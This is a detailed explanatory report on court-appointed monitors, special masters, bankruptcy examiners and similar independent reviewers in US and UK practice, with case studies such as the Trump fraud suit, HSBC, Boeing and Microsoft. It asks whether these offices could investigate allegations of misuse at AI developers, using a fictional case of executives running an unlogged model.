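# Court-appointed monitors, special masters and examiners as interim reviewers of companies, and their possible use at AI developers

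## The gap between an allegation and a finding

Courts, prosecutors and regulators sometimes send an independent outsider into a company to examine what they cannot see themselves. The practice is well established in the United States and Britain and takes many forms. A former judge checks a property company's financial statements while the state's fraud suit against it is pending. Software experts keep an office on Microsoft's campus and read its source code. A consultancy reviews a bank's defences against money laundering and reports to the bank's regulator.

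Many monitors, special masters and examiners start work after a finding, which is a formal conclusion by a court, regulator or prosecutor about what a company did. They check that the company keeps its promises or obeys an order. Others conduct an interim review, which is an independent inspection that an authority orders, or that the company agrees to, before anyone has found that the company did wrong. An interim review is harder to justify because it intrudes on a company that may be innocent. It is most useful when nobody outside the company can tell whether the company did wrong.

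This problem could easily arise at companies that develop artificial intelligence. A developer can run a model internally before the public knows it exists, and only some of its staff can see who uses it and for what. If one of them alleges misuse, outsiders have little evidence by which to judge the claim. A technical reviewer, meaning an outsider able to examine the developer's models, logs and code, could in principle investigate confidentially and report back. It is an open question whether the older offices of monitor, master and examiner offer a workable pattern for that role.

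### Some legal vocabulary

A court settles disputes that other people bring to it, and its judges do not go looking for wrongdoing themselves. They can order the parties to act or to stop, and can punish anyone who disobeys. A prosecutor is a government lawyer who decides whether to charge someone with a crime and then has to prove the charge. A regulator is a public agency that supervises an industry or activity under powers that a legislature gave it, such as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms.

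Early in a lawsuit, a judge can grant a preliminary injunction to keep things steady until the trial. It orders a party to do something or to stop doing it. A judge who grants one has usually formed a view of which side will probably win, but that view is not a finding.

Each American state also has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can investigate businesses and sue them on the public's behalf. In *People v Trump*, the trial judge Arthur Engoron (2022) explained that New York's attorney general can ask a court, on five days' notice, for an injunction against a business that engages in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. The attorney general can also take evidence and issue subpoenas to support the request.

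### Why authorities look before they speak

People who accuse a company rarely have the records that would prove their claims, because the company holds them. In the New York case, for example, the state alleged that Donald Trump and his company had for years inflated the value of their properties in the annual financial statements they gave to lenders and insurers. The insurer Zurich could read the statements only at the company's offices, while the chief financial officer, Allen Weisselberg, watched. Weisselberg told Zurich's underwriter that outside professional firms had set the values. On the evidence before him at that early stage, Engoron concluded that the company had made them up. The accounting firm that compiled the statements had not audited them, as it stated in its cover letter. The attorney general's office, which could issue subpoenas, investigated for three years before it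 sued.

An authority with subpoena power often needs no outside reviewer. But a subpoena has to describe the documents it demands, and the company then searches its own files. That works well for bank statements and signed contracts, but badly when the investigator does not know what the relevant system is called, or when the important evidence is the absence of a record that should exist. A reviewer inside the company, with the skill to follow a trail from one system to the next, can ask the second question after seeing the answer to the first.

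Authorities also hold back because an accusation does damage even if it later proves false. The Department of Justice's *Confidentiality and Media Contacts Policy*, which binds US federal prosecutors (state attorneys general have their own rules), explains that disclosure can endanger witnesses, spoil an investigation, prejudice a defendant's rights or "unfairly damage the reputation of a person". Staff therefore generally do not confirm that an investigation exists, and they do not answer questions about its progress before prosecutors publicly file charges. The policy makes an exception when the public needs reassurance or protection. A press release issued after charges but before a finding of guilt should describe the charge as merely an accusation.

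The policy also covers people who ask for an investigation and then publicise the request. Officials may acknowledge receiving the request but should take care not to imply that an investigation will follow, because reviewing a request is different from opening an investigation.

Grand juries work under a similar restraint. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears a prosecutor's evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges. Maryland's highest court stated the rule in 1989: "if a grand jury does not indict, it may not publicly criticize" (quoted in New York Law Journal, 2026). The rule protects the reputations of people who have not been charged and so will have no trial at which to answer the criticism.

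A wrongly accused company's denial is weak evidence, because a guilty company would deny the allegation too. The company may also be unable to publish the records that would clear it without revealing trade secrets or customer data. An interim review can therefore help the accused as well as the accuser, if people trust the reviewer.

But if the authority stays silent while it decides and the allegation is true, the conduct continues and evidence can disappear. Engoron had a similar worry about the defendants' assets. He barred them from selling or transferring any non-cash asset listed in the 2021 financial statement without giving the attorney general and the court 14 days' prior written notice, partly to keep them from moving assets out of the court's reach before the trial.

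### The outsiders compared

The table below compares the outsiders whom authorities have used. Its entries are simplified, and each row is based on particular rules or a particular case.

A compliance monitor checks whether a company keeps the terms of a settlement or court order. The row covers monitors that US prosecutors require, often under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but suspend them while the company meets set conditions. It is based on two Department of Justice documents. *Monitor Selection for Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (2023) covers local federal prosecutors, and *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025), by Criminal Division head Matthew Galeotti, covers that division's lawyers.

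Under *Rule 53. Masters* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal judge can appoint a special master to carry out defined tasks in a lawsuit. An examiner is an independent investigator in a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the US procedure in which a company reorganises its debts while it keeps operating. The examiner's powers come from *Title 11* of the U.S. Code, and the investigation ordinarily ends in a public report. The appeals court stressed this public reporting in the case of the failed crypto exchange FTX, according to Temple Law School's *Third Circuit Rules Examiner Mandatory in FTX Bankruptcy* (2024).

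The interim monitor in the table is from the Trump case. Engoron ordered the appointment on 3 November 2022, six weeks after the attorney general sued and before the defendants had answered the complaint. Barbara Jones (2023), a former federal judge, started as monitor on 14 November.

A skilled person is an outside expert who reports on a firm when a UK financial regulator requires it. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, the FCA uses this power when it is concerned about a firm's activities or wants further analysis. It did so 31 times in the financial year 2025/26.

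A technical committee is a standing group of engineers and other experts that checks a technology company's compliance with a court judgment. The model is the three-person committee that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia provided for in its *Final Judgment* (2002) against Microsoft. The same court provided for another in its *Final Judgment* (2025) against Google over internet search.

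| Outsider | Who appoints | What triggers the appointment | Before or after a finding | Who pays | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance monitor | Prosecutors, from names the company proposes | A settlement or guilty plea, where prosecutors see a continuing risk | After | The company | Prosecutors and the company |
| Special master | The judge | Both sides consent, or the case involves work that the judge cannot do well or in time | Either | The parties, or a fund the court controls | The judge and the parties |
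| Examiner | The United States trustee (a federal bankruptcy official), on the court's order and with its approval | A request from the trustee or an interested party, plus large debts or a benefit to creditors and owners | Usually before | The bankrupt company's estate | The court, the creditors and ordinarily the public |
| Interim monitor (New York, 2022) | The judge, from names both sides propose | A request from the attorney general, with strong early evidence of fraud | Before | The defendants | The attorney general, the defendants and the judge |
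| Skilled person | The FCA, or the firm with the FCA's approval | The regulator's concern, or its wish for further analysis | Usually before | The firm | The FCA |
| Technical committee | The court, from names the government and the company propose | A judgment in an antitrust case | After | The company (Microsoft's case) | The government plaintiffs and the company |

The outsiders with the deepest technical access arrived only after a court had ruled against the company. Microsoft's committee could read the company's source code and question its programmers, but by then Microsoft had already lost on whether it broke antitrust law, according to Digital Trends' *Federal antitrust oversight of Microsoft formally ends*. The settlement itself contained no admission. Google's committee likewise followed a trial and a ruling that the company had unlawfully maintained its monopolies.

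Reviewers appointed before a finding depend on some existing legal authority over the company. An examiner can be appointed because the company has asked a bankruptcy court for protection from its creditors, and a skilled person because the FCA supervises the firm. In New York, the authority came from a lawsuit supported by a statute and extensive evidence. None of these applies to a solvent AI developer that has no comparable regulator and has not yet been sued.

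The inspected company pays in nearly every row of the table, including rows where a judge or a regulator controls the work, so payment by the company does not by itself rule out an independent review. But when the company pays, it matters more who chooses the reviewer and who can dismiss them.

### The engineer's allegation

The following case is fictional, and its facts stay the same wherever it comes up again.

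A former engineer at an AI developer tells a state attorney general that two company executives are running an unreleased model outside the company's normal logging and using it to gain leverage over public officials. The engineer has a few screenshots but no longer has access to the company's systems. The company denies the allegation.

The attorney general cannot responsibly say anything in public on this evidence. The screenshot shows one screen at one moment, and it might be forged. Even if it is genuine, it might mean less than the engineer thinks, since a developer could have honest reasons to keep a model off its ordinary logs, such as a security test that it wants few employees to know about. Yet the allegation is specific and serious, and someone in the engineer's position might well have seen what the engineer describes.

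When Engoron ordered a monitor, he had a 222-page complaint with dozens of exhibits, including the disputed financial statements and sworn testimony from the company's former finance chief and its outside accountant. He noted that the defendants had offered no statement from anyone with personal knowledge to rebut it. The attorney general in the engineer's case has nothing close to that evidence, and an AI developer that denies the story could probably find employees willing to swear to the denial.

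Records that would settle the matter may well exist. The allegation combines several claims, and each depends on different records.

The scheduling system, the software that assigns jobs to the company's computers and records which account requested them, should show whether the model ran at all. Access records for the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, could help show who loaded it. If the company rents its computers, the cloud provider has its own billing and usage data and is one of the few outside sources.

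The claim that the runs escaped the normal logging is harder to check, because the engineer is alleging that log entries are missing. A reviewer would have to compare the computing jobs with the logs of prompts and answers and look for jobs that left no entry. The change history of the logging software could show who switched it off and what reason they gave. The company would hold these records, along with any written approval for a confidential test, which is the document most likely to clear the executives.

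Computer records may never establish the purpose of the runs. The best evidence would be the prompts and outputs, if copies survive. Without them, a reviewer would have to rely on the executives' messages, calendars and notes, some perhaps on personal phones, and on whatever the officials received. An official under pressure may have kept a threatening message, or may have strong reasons to keep quiet about it.

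The engineer has only the screenshots and any metadata showing when and on what device they were made. Nearly all the other evidence is on systems the company runs, and the two executives may have authority over the staff who run them. Companies also commonly delete old logs on a schedule to save storage and protect privacy, so in an investigation at New York's three-year pace, the scheduling data could be deleted before investigators requested it, without anyone intending to destroy evidence.

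## Compliance monitors under settlements with prosecutors

A compliance monitor has much of the access that a reviewer would need in the engineer's case, but starts work after the dispute about what happened has ended. By then the company has settled and has usually accepted a statement of facts describing its own misconduct. The monitor takes those facts as given and usually checks whether the company now runs an effective compliance programme, which is the set of rules, training, controls and internal checks that should stop employees from breaking the law.

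Prosecutors can require a monitor in three kinds of settlement. In a plea agreement, the company pleads guilty in court. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but suspend them, then drop them at the end of a set term if the company has met the conditions. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges as long as the company complies. US prosecutors signed eight deferred prosecution agreements and six non-prosecution agreements in 2025, according to the *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies in these cases. Most of the year's other 60 corporate resolutions were guilty pleas.

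A suspended charge gives the monitor leverage, because a monitor who meets obstruction can go to prosecutors, who can revive the charge. They should find it easy to prove, since the company has already admitted the facts. Under a 2023 Department of Justice policy for local federal prosecutors, monitors should promptly alert prosecutors if the company denies them information or access to staff. An interim reviewer at an AI developer would have no suspended charge or admitted facts to rely on.

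### How a monitorship runs

Under the memorandum that Galeotti issued for the Criminal Division in May 2025, the company proposes three to five candidates for monitor, normally about 20 business days after signing the settlement, and says which one it prefers. Each candidate certifies that they have not worked for the company in the past two years, hold no interest in it and have no relationship with its managers. The company certifies that it will not employ the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. The 2023 policy for local prosecutors sets this ban at three years and also applies it to the monitor's firm and team.

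The prosecutors on the case interview the candidates and recommend one. A standing committee that includes an ethics official votes on the recommendation, and the head of the division reviews it. The office of the deputy attorney general, the department's second-ranking official, makes the final decision. If the company proposes only unsuitable candidates and its delay is holding up the settlement, prosecutors can suggest names themselves.

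The memorandum allows 60 business days, about twelve weeks, for selecting the monitor. That delay probably does little harm when the company has already admitted the facts, but in the engineer's case the company might not keep its scheduling logs that long.

Once in place, the monitor drafts a work plan and submits it with a budget. The company can comment on the plan. According to Gibson Dunn's summary of their terms, recent monitors at the commodity trader Glencore, the defence manufacturer Raytheon and TD Bank could examine facilities, internal systems and records, and could question employees. Such monitors typically run their own tests as well as reviewing the company's. At a bank, for example, a monitor could draw a sample of payments and check whether the screening software flagged the ones it should have.

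The monitor sends each report to the company and the prosecutors at the same time, and may show the company a draft first. The monitor has no power to give orders, but the company must carry out every recommendation by a deadline unless it can persuade the prosecutors, who could prosecute it, that it should not have to.

At the end of the agreement, the company's leaders personally certify, under penalty of law, that they have put in place a compliance programme reasonably designed to prevent the misconduct from recurring. Galeotti's memorandum requires this certificate in every Criminal Division settlement, with or without a monitor, and treats it as a reason why some companies do not need a monitor.

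A monitor's term is usually about three years. Under the 2023 policy, prosecutors may shorten it if the company improves faster than they expected, and may lengthen it or widen the monitor's scope if new concerns emerge.

### US policy from 2008 to 2026

The rules for selecting monitors date from a dispute over patronage. In March 2008 a congressional subcommittee questioned John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, about a monitorship he had received without competitive bidding. Critics worried that former prosecutors were earning millions of dollars from such appointments. That year Craig Morford, the acting deputy attorney general, issued the memorandum that later policies build on. He required each part of the Justice Department to form a committee to consider candidates, and told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's likely benefits against the cost and the effect on the company's operations.

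The new rules seem to have worked for choosing monitors. According to *Corporate Crime* (2009), testimony to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, prosecutors had followed the guidance when they selected monitors, but the department could have better communicated its role in resolving conflicts between monitors and companies. In 2010 the department issued principles for handling such disputes.

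Since then the department's willingness to impose monitors has changed more than the rules for choosing them. *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes several reversals. In 2018 Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, encouraged prosecutors to use monitors only where they saw a "demonstrable need". In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, dropped the suggestion that monitors were an exception and told prosecutors they could require one whenever appropriate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022), which argues for business, objected that Monaco's policies did not appear to be based on data.

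In September 2022 Monaco required every part of the department without a public selection process to adopt one. In March 2023 Kenneth Polite, Benczkowski's successor, gathered the changes into one memorandum. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations* explains that prosecutors were to start with no presumption for or against a monitor and consider ten factors. The standards for the monitor now applied to the monitor's team too.

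Local prosecutors received a similar list of ten factors. Several concern whether senior managers approved or ignored the misconduct, whether compliance staff took part, and whether the company reported itself.

Galeotti's memorandum of 12 May 2025 cut the Criminal Division's list to four. Prosecutors now consider

- the risk that the company will commit further crimes that significantly affect US interests, such as sanctions evasion or foreign bribery;
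- whether a regulator or other government body already provides enough oversight;
- how good the company's compliance programme and culture are when it settles; and
- whether the company can test and update its own controls.

If prosecutors ever settled with an AI developer that had no strong regulator, the second factor would count in favour of a monitor.

The memorandum also tightened control of monitoring costs. Each settlement must cap the monitor's hourly rates, and the monitor must submit a budget for the whole job, with expected staff numbers and hours. Before each phase, the monitor must update the estimate and get the division's approval. The company, the monitor and the prosecutors must meet together at least twice a year.

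Galeotti also gave a speech to compliance staff from the finance industry on the day of the new policy. *Head of the Criminal Division, Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks* records him saying of monitors that "you can expect to see fewer of them going forward". The division was also reviewing every existing monitorship and would narrow or end some.

Gibson Dunn found that the Criminal Division imposed no monitor in any corporate settlement in 2025. Local federal prosecutors imposed none either, although one of their settlements, with the mustard maker Old Dutch, gave an "independent consultant" nearly all of a monitor's powers. Courts did appoint monitors for two shipping companies that pleaded guilty to pollution offences that year. But when prosecutors wanted continuing oversight in 2025, they mostly relied on companies to report on themselves.

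Lists of the monitorships that ended early differ. Gibson Dunn lists Glencore, whose two monitors the department dismissed in March 2025, before the new policy, and NatWest Markets, part of a British banking group, whose monitorship ended that September. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, adds the shipbuilder Austal USA and reports that both NatWest and Austal agreed to stricter reporting in exchange. Austal's monitors had probably done little work, since the U.S. Department of Justice's own list, *Monitorships*, dates their appointment to 2025. *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships* (Owen, 2026) also includes the waste company Stericycle, though Gibson Dunn says the whole deferred prosecution agreement ended early in that case. In June 2025, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported, Galeotti said that the review was nearly finished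 and that some monitorships would continue.

The broader retreat from corporate enforcement continued in 2026. By October, the administration had cancelled enforcement actions against 205 corporations that it had inherited from its predecessor, according to *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. The figure covers enforcement of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many monitorships ended.

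Companies can also now avoid a monitor by reporting their own misconduct. Under Galeotti's 2025 policy, one that does so in good faith but slightly too late for full leniency can still get a non-prosecution agreement with no monitor. In March 2026 the department issued a revised self-disclosure policy covering all its divisions. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) reports that Extreme Networks was the first company to receive such a "near-miss" agreement under the revised policy. The company had sold networking equipment to a Russian weapons manufacturer and disclosed this only when press coverage was imminent.

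By contrast, civil antitrust settlements often allow for a monitor. Owen counted ten civil settlements by the department's Antitrust Division between May 2025 and March 2026, and six of them did. Owen works for a firm that sells monitoring services, but offers a plausible explanation. When a company sells off a business to get a merger approved, usually no regulator checks whether it keeps its promises, so the division has to check itself or appoint someone.

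### Complaints about cost and scope

Monitors are criticized partly for their cost. Glencore's two units reported $142 million in monitor-related costs over 2023 and 2024, according to CryptoRank, about an eighth of the more than $1.1 billion that Glencore had agreed to pay US authorities in 2022. According to Morgan Lewis, such bills went unchallenged because companies were wary of complaining about a monitor's costs and the government was reluctant to interfere. Some people called the arrangement a "blank check". Sandra Moser, the account's lead author, once ran the Justice Department's Fraud Section and sat on its committee for selecting monitors.

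Galeotti also said in his speech that unsupervised monitors can become adversaries of the companies they watch, stray from their task and interfere with the business. He added that the money spent on a monitor might do more good if it went to the company's own compliance staff or to compensating victims.

Budgets and fee caps address the complaint about unlimited bills, with the advantage that prosecutors, rather than the company, approve the spending. But they could also make a monitor less effective. A monitor who finds something unexpected in the second year has to justify the extra work before anyone will pay for it, and may decide not to pursue it. This would matter even more in an interim review, because a reviewer looking for model runs that left no log entry cannot say at the start how many systems the search will involve.

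The complaint about adversarial monitors is harder to assess. Some friction is a sign that the monitor is testing things the company would prefer to leave untested, but an outsider can also easily misunderstand a business and demand pointless changes. Under Galeotti's memorandum, prosecutors should not assume that a company is careless about compliance because it disputes a recommendation, or treat a monitor's reasonable request as an intrusion.

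Owen argues that hiring a monitor for a limited period may also cost less than building a permanent compliance team if a company has to do something only once, such as separating a business that it is selling.

### Whether monitors change conduct

Galeotti told the finance industry that the costs of monitors often outweigh their value, but gave no figures for the value. The department's critics have also struggled to put figures on that value. When GAO completed its review in December 2009, the department had no measures for judging whether deferred and non-prosecution agreements helped reduce corporate crime, and GAO recommended that the department evaluate their effectiveness. Judges, who might have provided an outside check, told GAO they had little involvement in the agreements.

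Legal scholars have mostly studied how monitorships work and how they should work. Vikramaditya Khanna and Timothy Dickinson's *The Corporate Monitor* (2007) drew on interviews with monitors to describe their usual powers, and proposed that monitors owe duties to the company's shareholders. Veronica Root Martinez argued in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) that the public learns too little about how monitorships turn out. Neither measures whether companies with monitors later commit fewer offences.

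Such a measurement would be difficult. Prosecutors tend to impose monitors on the companies they trust least, so those companies might reoffend more often even if every monitor did a good job. Monitors also find offences that would otherwise stay hidden, which makes their companies look worse than companies without monitors. The policy reversals might help with the first problem, because similar companies that settled shortly before and after May 2025 faced very different chances of getting a monitor, for reasons unrelated to their conduct. But there are few such companies, and any new offences could take years to come to light.

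That leaves individual cases, of which HSBC and Boeing are among the most instructive.

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, accepted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder money through its US arm, and agreed to pay US authorities about $1.9 billion. The monitor, former New York prosecutor Michael Cherkasky, reviewed the bank's operations around the world. In April 2015 prosecutors gave the supervising judge a summary of his latest report. Cherkasky had found that HSBC was making progress, but too slowly, and that managers in one part of its US business had resisted criticism from the bank's internal auditors. An appeals court later kept the full report secret. When the five years ended in December 2017, prosecutors dropped the charges.

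Prosecutors probably would not have heard about those managers from HSBC itself, so the monitor gave them useful information. It is less clear whether the bank's conduct changed enough. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists used leaked bank reports to the US Treasury to report that HSBC had moved money for an alleged Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014, after the agreement began. A defender of the monitorship could reply that these were its first two years, too early to expect the new controls to be finished.

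In January 2021, Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement to settle a charge that it had concealed information about the 737 MAX's flight-control software from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator. Two crashes of that model had killed 346 people. The agreement had a three-year term and no independent monitor, so prosecutors depended largely on Boeing's own reports about its compliance programme. In January 2024, two days before the term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors said Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme against fraud. Boeing disputed this.

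A monitor might not have prevented the accident. The agreement was about fraud, particularly dishonesty towards regulators, so a monitor would not necessarily have inspected how workers fitted panels. But the alleged breach concerned the compliance programme, which a monitor would have tested. Prosecutors would have had an independent account of the programme's weaknesses while the agreement was still running. Instead, they announced the breach four months after the term had expired.

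Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, objecting to how the government would choose the monitor and to the court's small role. Boeing and the government then signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2025 that replaced the monitor with an "independent compliance consultant".

Gibson Dunn's comparison of the two roles suggests that Boeing gained a lot from the change. Boeing chooses the consultant, subject to the department's approval, and writes the work plan with the consultant. The consultant helps Boeing assess its own programme, partly by observing Boeing's tests of itself, and takes Boeing's input when writing reports for the department. Boeing can turn down a recommendation if it gives a reason. The agreement does not specify what the consultant may see. A consultant on these terms could be a useful adviser to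 a company that wants to improve, but would be a poor choice to investigate the engineer's allegation, because the executives under suspicion could influence both the questions and the report.

In a more recent case, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 over failures to prevent money laundering, in a $4.3 billion settlement that included a three-year monitor. Blockhead (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that by September 2025 Binance was in talks to replace the monitor with stricter reporting of its own. A year later the monitor was still in place, and *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) reported that federal prosecutors were investigating whether the company had violated sanctions on Iran. A monitor's report can itself alert prosecutors, and nobody has yet established that Binance broke the law again, so the investigation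 does not prove that the monitor failed. But prosecutors still had to investigate the new allegation themselves, even with a monitor at the company.

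## Special masters and court-appointed experts

A special master can start work much earlier than a compliance monitor, while the two sides of a lawsuit still dispute the facts. Judges have used masters to compare rival programmers' source code and to settle disputes over which documents a company must hand over. But a judge cannot appoint a master until someone has sued, and the judge must still make the main decision in the case.

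### How an appointment works

If the parties consent, Rule 53 lets a federal judge appoint a master for almost any task they agree on. Without their consent, the judge can appoint one for work before or after the trial if no judge in the district can do that work effectively and in time. The requirements are much stricter for letting a master hear part of the trial itself. The issue must be one that a judge rather than a jury would decide, and the case must involve an "exceptional condition", or a set of accounts to work through, or a difficult calculation of damages.

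The committee that drafts the federal rules said in a 2003 note that a master's pretrial work can include investigations, which "a judge might not feel free to undertake". Such investigative work would suit an interim review.

Before making the appointment, the judge must tell the parties and hear their objections, and any party can suggest candidates. The candidate swears a statement disclosing possible conflicts of interest, under the same test that disqualifies judges. The judge's order must then set out

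- the master's duties, including any investigation, and the limits on the master's authority;
- when the master may speak privately with the judge or with one party;
- which records the master must keep and file;
- the deadlines and the standard by which the judge will review the master's work; and
- how the master will be paid.

Private conversations with a special master need a rule because a party cannot correct errors in what the master hears if it does not know what was said. In the engineer's case, though, a reviewer might need to speak to the judge alone so that the two executives would not learn which logs the reviewer planned to check next.

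A special master can take all appropriate steps to do the job and, when holding a hearing, can compel people to give evidence, unless the appointing order limits these powers. The master can also penalise a party that withholds evidence, but only the judge can hold anyone in contempt of court. The master files a report and gives each party a copy unless the judge orders otherwise, so a review can be confidential only if the judge agrees to restrict the report.

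The parties normally have 21 days to object. The judge must then decide every disputed point of fact or law without deferring to the master, unless the parties have agreed to a lighter review or to treat the master's factual findings as final. This could be awkward in a technical case, since a judge who appointed an engineer because the logs were too hard to follow would still have to resolve any dispute about what they showed.

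The judge also divides the master's fee between the parties, considering their means and how much each did to make the appointment necessary. The judge can change the split after deciding the case. ACAN (2023), the professional body for court-appointed neutrals, warns in its handbook that governments may be legally immune from paying. If an attorney general sued an AI developer, the company could therefore have to pay for the whole review, even if the review cleared it.

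### What a judge may not hand over

The main limit on masters comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *La Buy v. Howes Leather Co.* (1957). A trial judge had spent years on two private antitrust cases. When he heard that one would take six weeks to try, he referred both to a master, who was to hear the evidence and draft findings of fact and conclusions of law. The judge cited his crowded calendar, the complexity of the cases and the time they would take.

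The Supreme Court rejected all three reasons and upheld an appeals court's order cancelling the references. It said that masters could help a judge with specific tasks but not replace the judge, and that the complexity of a case was a reason for an experienced judge to hear it. A master could still work out what each plaintiff had lost once the judge had decided who was liable.

Forty-one years later, an appeals court applied this limit to Microsoft. The company had settled a 1994 antitrust suit by accepting a court-enforced agreement. The agreement barred it from making computer manufacturers license another product to get Windows, but allowed it to develop "integrated products". The Justice Department later accused Microsoft of breaking the agreement by requiring manufacturers to take its web browser with Windows 95. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found the agreement too ambiguous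 to hold Microsoft in contempt. In December 1997 he appointed the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig as master to help resolve what the agreement meant. Lessig was to supervise the exchange of evidence and propose findings and legal conclusions.

Microsoft objected that it had no chance to examine Lessig for bias before his appointment, and pointed to several of his writings (Microsoft, 1997). The appeals court stopped his work on 2 February 1998 (Microsoft, 1998) and cancelled the appointment in June.

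Williams (1998), in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*, wrote for three judges who agreed that Jackson should not have referred the dispute to Lessig. The Justice Department had argued that Lessig was only helping with a remedy. Williams answered that nobody had yet decided what the agreement required, so the parties' rights were still in dispute. The department also relied on the complexity of the technology, but the agreement was in plain English, and the doubt was about what its drafters had intended. It also argued that Jackson would review Lessig's conclusions afresh. Williams found no such promise in the order and thought one would have made no difference. Without the parties' consent, a judge trying a case without a jury can refer only side issues such as the exchange of evidence and the remedy, so Williams concluded that Jackson had imposed a "surrogate judge" on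 them.

Judge Patricia Wald noted in a separate opinion that Lessig had already written to the lawyers with his own reading of the disputed clause. She found his reading plausible. The court did not rule on whether he was biased.

In 1998, Rule 53 required a judge in a non-jury trial to accept a master's factual findings unless they were clearly wrong. Under the current rule, the judge decides disputed facts afresh. But the rule keeps the "exceptional condition" test, and its drafters wrote that the test would have the same force as before, so an appointment like Lessig's would probably still fail.

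In the engineer's case, the central question would be whether the executives used a hidden model to pressure officials. A master could not decide that without both sides' consent, but could probably copy the scheduling records before the company deleted them and check whether the company had handed over everything it should have. Microsoft's later technical committee did not face this limit because it started work after the judgment.

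### Experts and advisers

Williams suggested that a judge could also get technical help by appointing an expert witness under *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses* of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A master runs part of the case for the judge, whereas a court-appointed expert gives evidence. The expert reports their findings to both sides, who can question the expert before the trial and cross-examine them in court. Williams thought this much better than "unilateral, unnoticed deputization of a vice-judge". Under the rule, the parties in most civil cases pay the expert in shares that the judge sets, and they can still call their own experts.

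The rule's drafters worried that jurors would trust a court-appointed expert too much. The textbook chapter *Court-Appointed Experts* (Carolina Academic Press) quotes their fear of an "aura of infallibility". Judges can choose not to tell the jury who appointed the expert. Judges seldom use the rule, and the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, did a study after a member of its board asked why.

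A judge can also appoint a technical adviser, a less formal role. Cecil and Willging, in *Court-Appointed Experts*, trace this power to a court's inherent authority rather than to Rule 706. The adviser explains the technology to the judge and does not testify. This is quick and private, but the parties may have no chance to challenge the adviser's mistakes.

Judges still look for neutral help when a case depends on technology they do not understand. In February 2026, a federal judge hearing a patent suit over Logitech's computer mice admitted that the technology was outside his comfort zone. He pressed both sides to find a neutral expert to help him "get this right", according to the Daily Journal's *Expert appointed to help judge 'get it right' in Logitech mouse dispute* (2026).

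A party's own expert works for the side that pays. A company therefore has reason to resist giving its most valuable code to a rival's expert, even an honest and able one. Appointing a neutral reviewer can sometimes resolve that objection.

### Comparing source code in confidence

In February 2014, Judge Victoria Roberts of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan appointed the computer scientist Lee Hollaar as master in *Robotic Vision Technologies LLC et al v. Shafi*. He was to look for similarities, duplication and derivation between two sets of code. Robotic Vision owned the first, the code for a program called Reliabot. An earlier company, Braintech, had acquired it from Adil Shafi and his businesses in August 2008. The second was the code for vision software that Shafi went on to sell to customers. For Shafi's software, the comparison covered seven months from late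 November 2008 and a year from December 2012.

Each side had to send Hollaar a laptop containing its code, the tools to build a working program from it, and its programmers' code repositories with full metadata. Using separate laptops kept the two sides' code apart.

Roberts also dealt with the risk that the code on Shafi's laptop was not the code he had sold. Hollaar had to hold a conference call with the parties, their lawyers and their experts to agree on procedures, including which physical items he would need to confirm that customers' machines had run the same code.

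Hollaar could not speak to either side alone, and he had to copy both sides' lawyers on every email. He could speak privately to Roberts about the scope and performance of his duties. He could not issue orders. A protective order, which he signed, made the code and any report that revealed proprietary information highly confidential. He had to send the lawyers a draft report by 2 May, and they had 20 days to comment and another ten to respond to each other's comments. He had to file the final report under seal by 24 June.

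Hollaar charged $300 an hour. Each side paid half and put down $5,000 in advance. Shafi had accepted Hollaar as master but wanted the loser to pay the whole fee. Roberts imposed the equal split anyway.

The schedule allowed 18 weeks from appointment to final report, only six weeks more than the Justice Department's Criminal Division allows for selecting a compliance monitor. The schedule could be that short partly because Hollaar had a narrow question and knew which code he needed. A reviewer of the engineer's allegation would have no second laptop to compare with the first. If the company chose what to copy onto the laptop, it could leave out the runs the reviewer was looking for, so the reviewer would have to examine the company's own systems.

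### Wider access and discovery disputes

The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas proposed access of that kind in the litigation over a breach of AT&T's customer data. Its *Case Management Order #4* (2024) named Craig Ball, a lawyer and certified computer forensic examiner, as the proposed master for electronic records and discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other. The parties would have to give Ball access to any staff, vendors, documents, software, databases, devices, systems and premises under their control that he needed for his work.

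Unlike Hollaar, Ball could also speak privately to either side and to the judge, but he could not tell the judge anything of substance that a party had told him in private. A party could not withhold a document from him by claiming legal privilege, but showing it to him would not waive the privilege. A similar rule could help a reviewer at an AI developer, where the written approval for a confidential test might be in a lawyer's files.

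Ball's proposed rate was $750 an hour, split equally between AT&T and the plaintiffs. The judge gave the parties until 11 September 2024 to consent or object. Despite the broad access, Ball's proposed task was to help the parties exchange evidence and to settle their disputes about it, not to investigate who had caused the breach.

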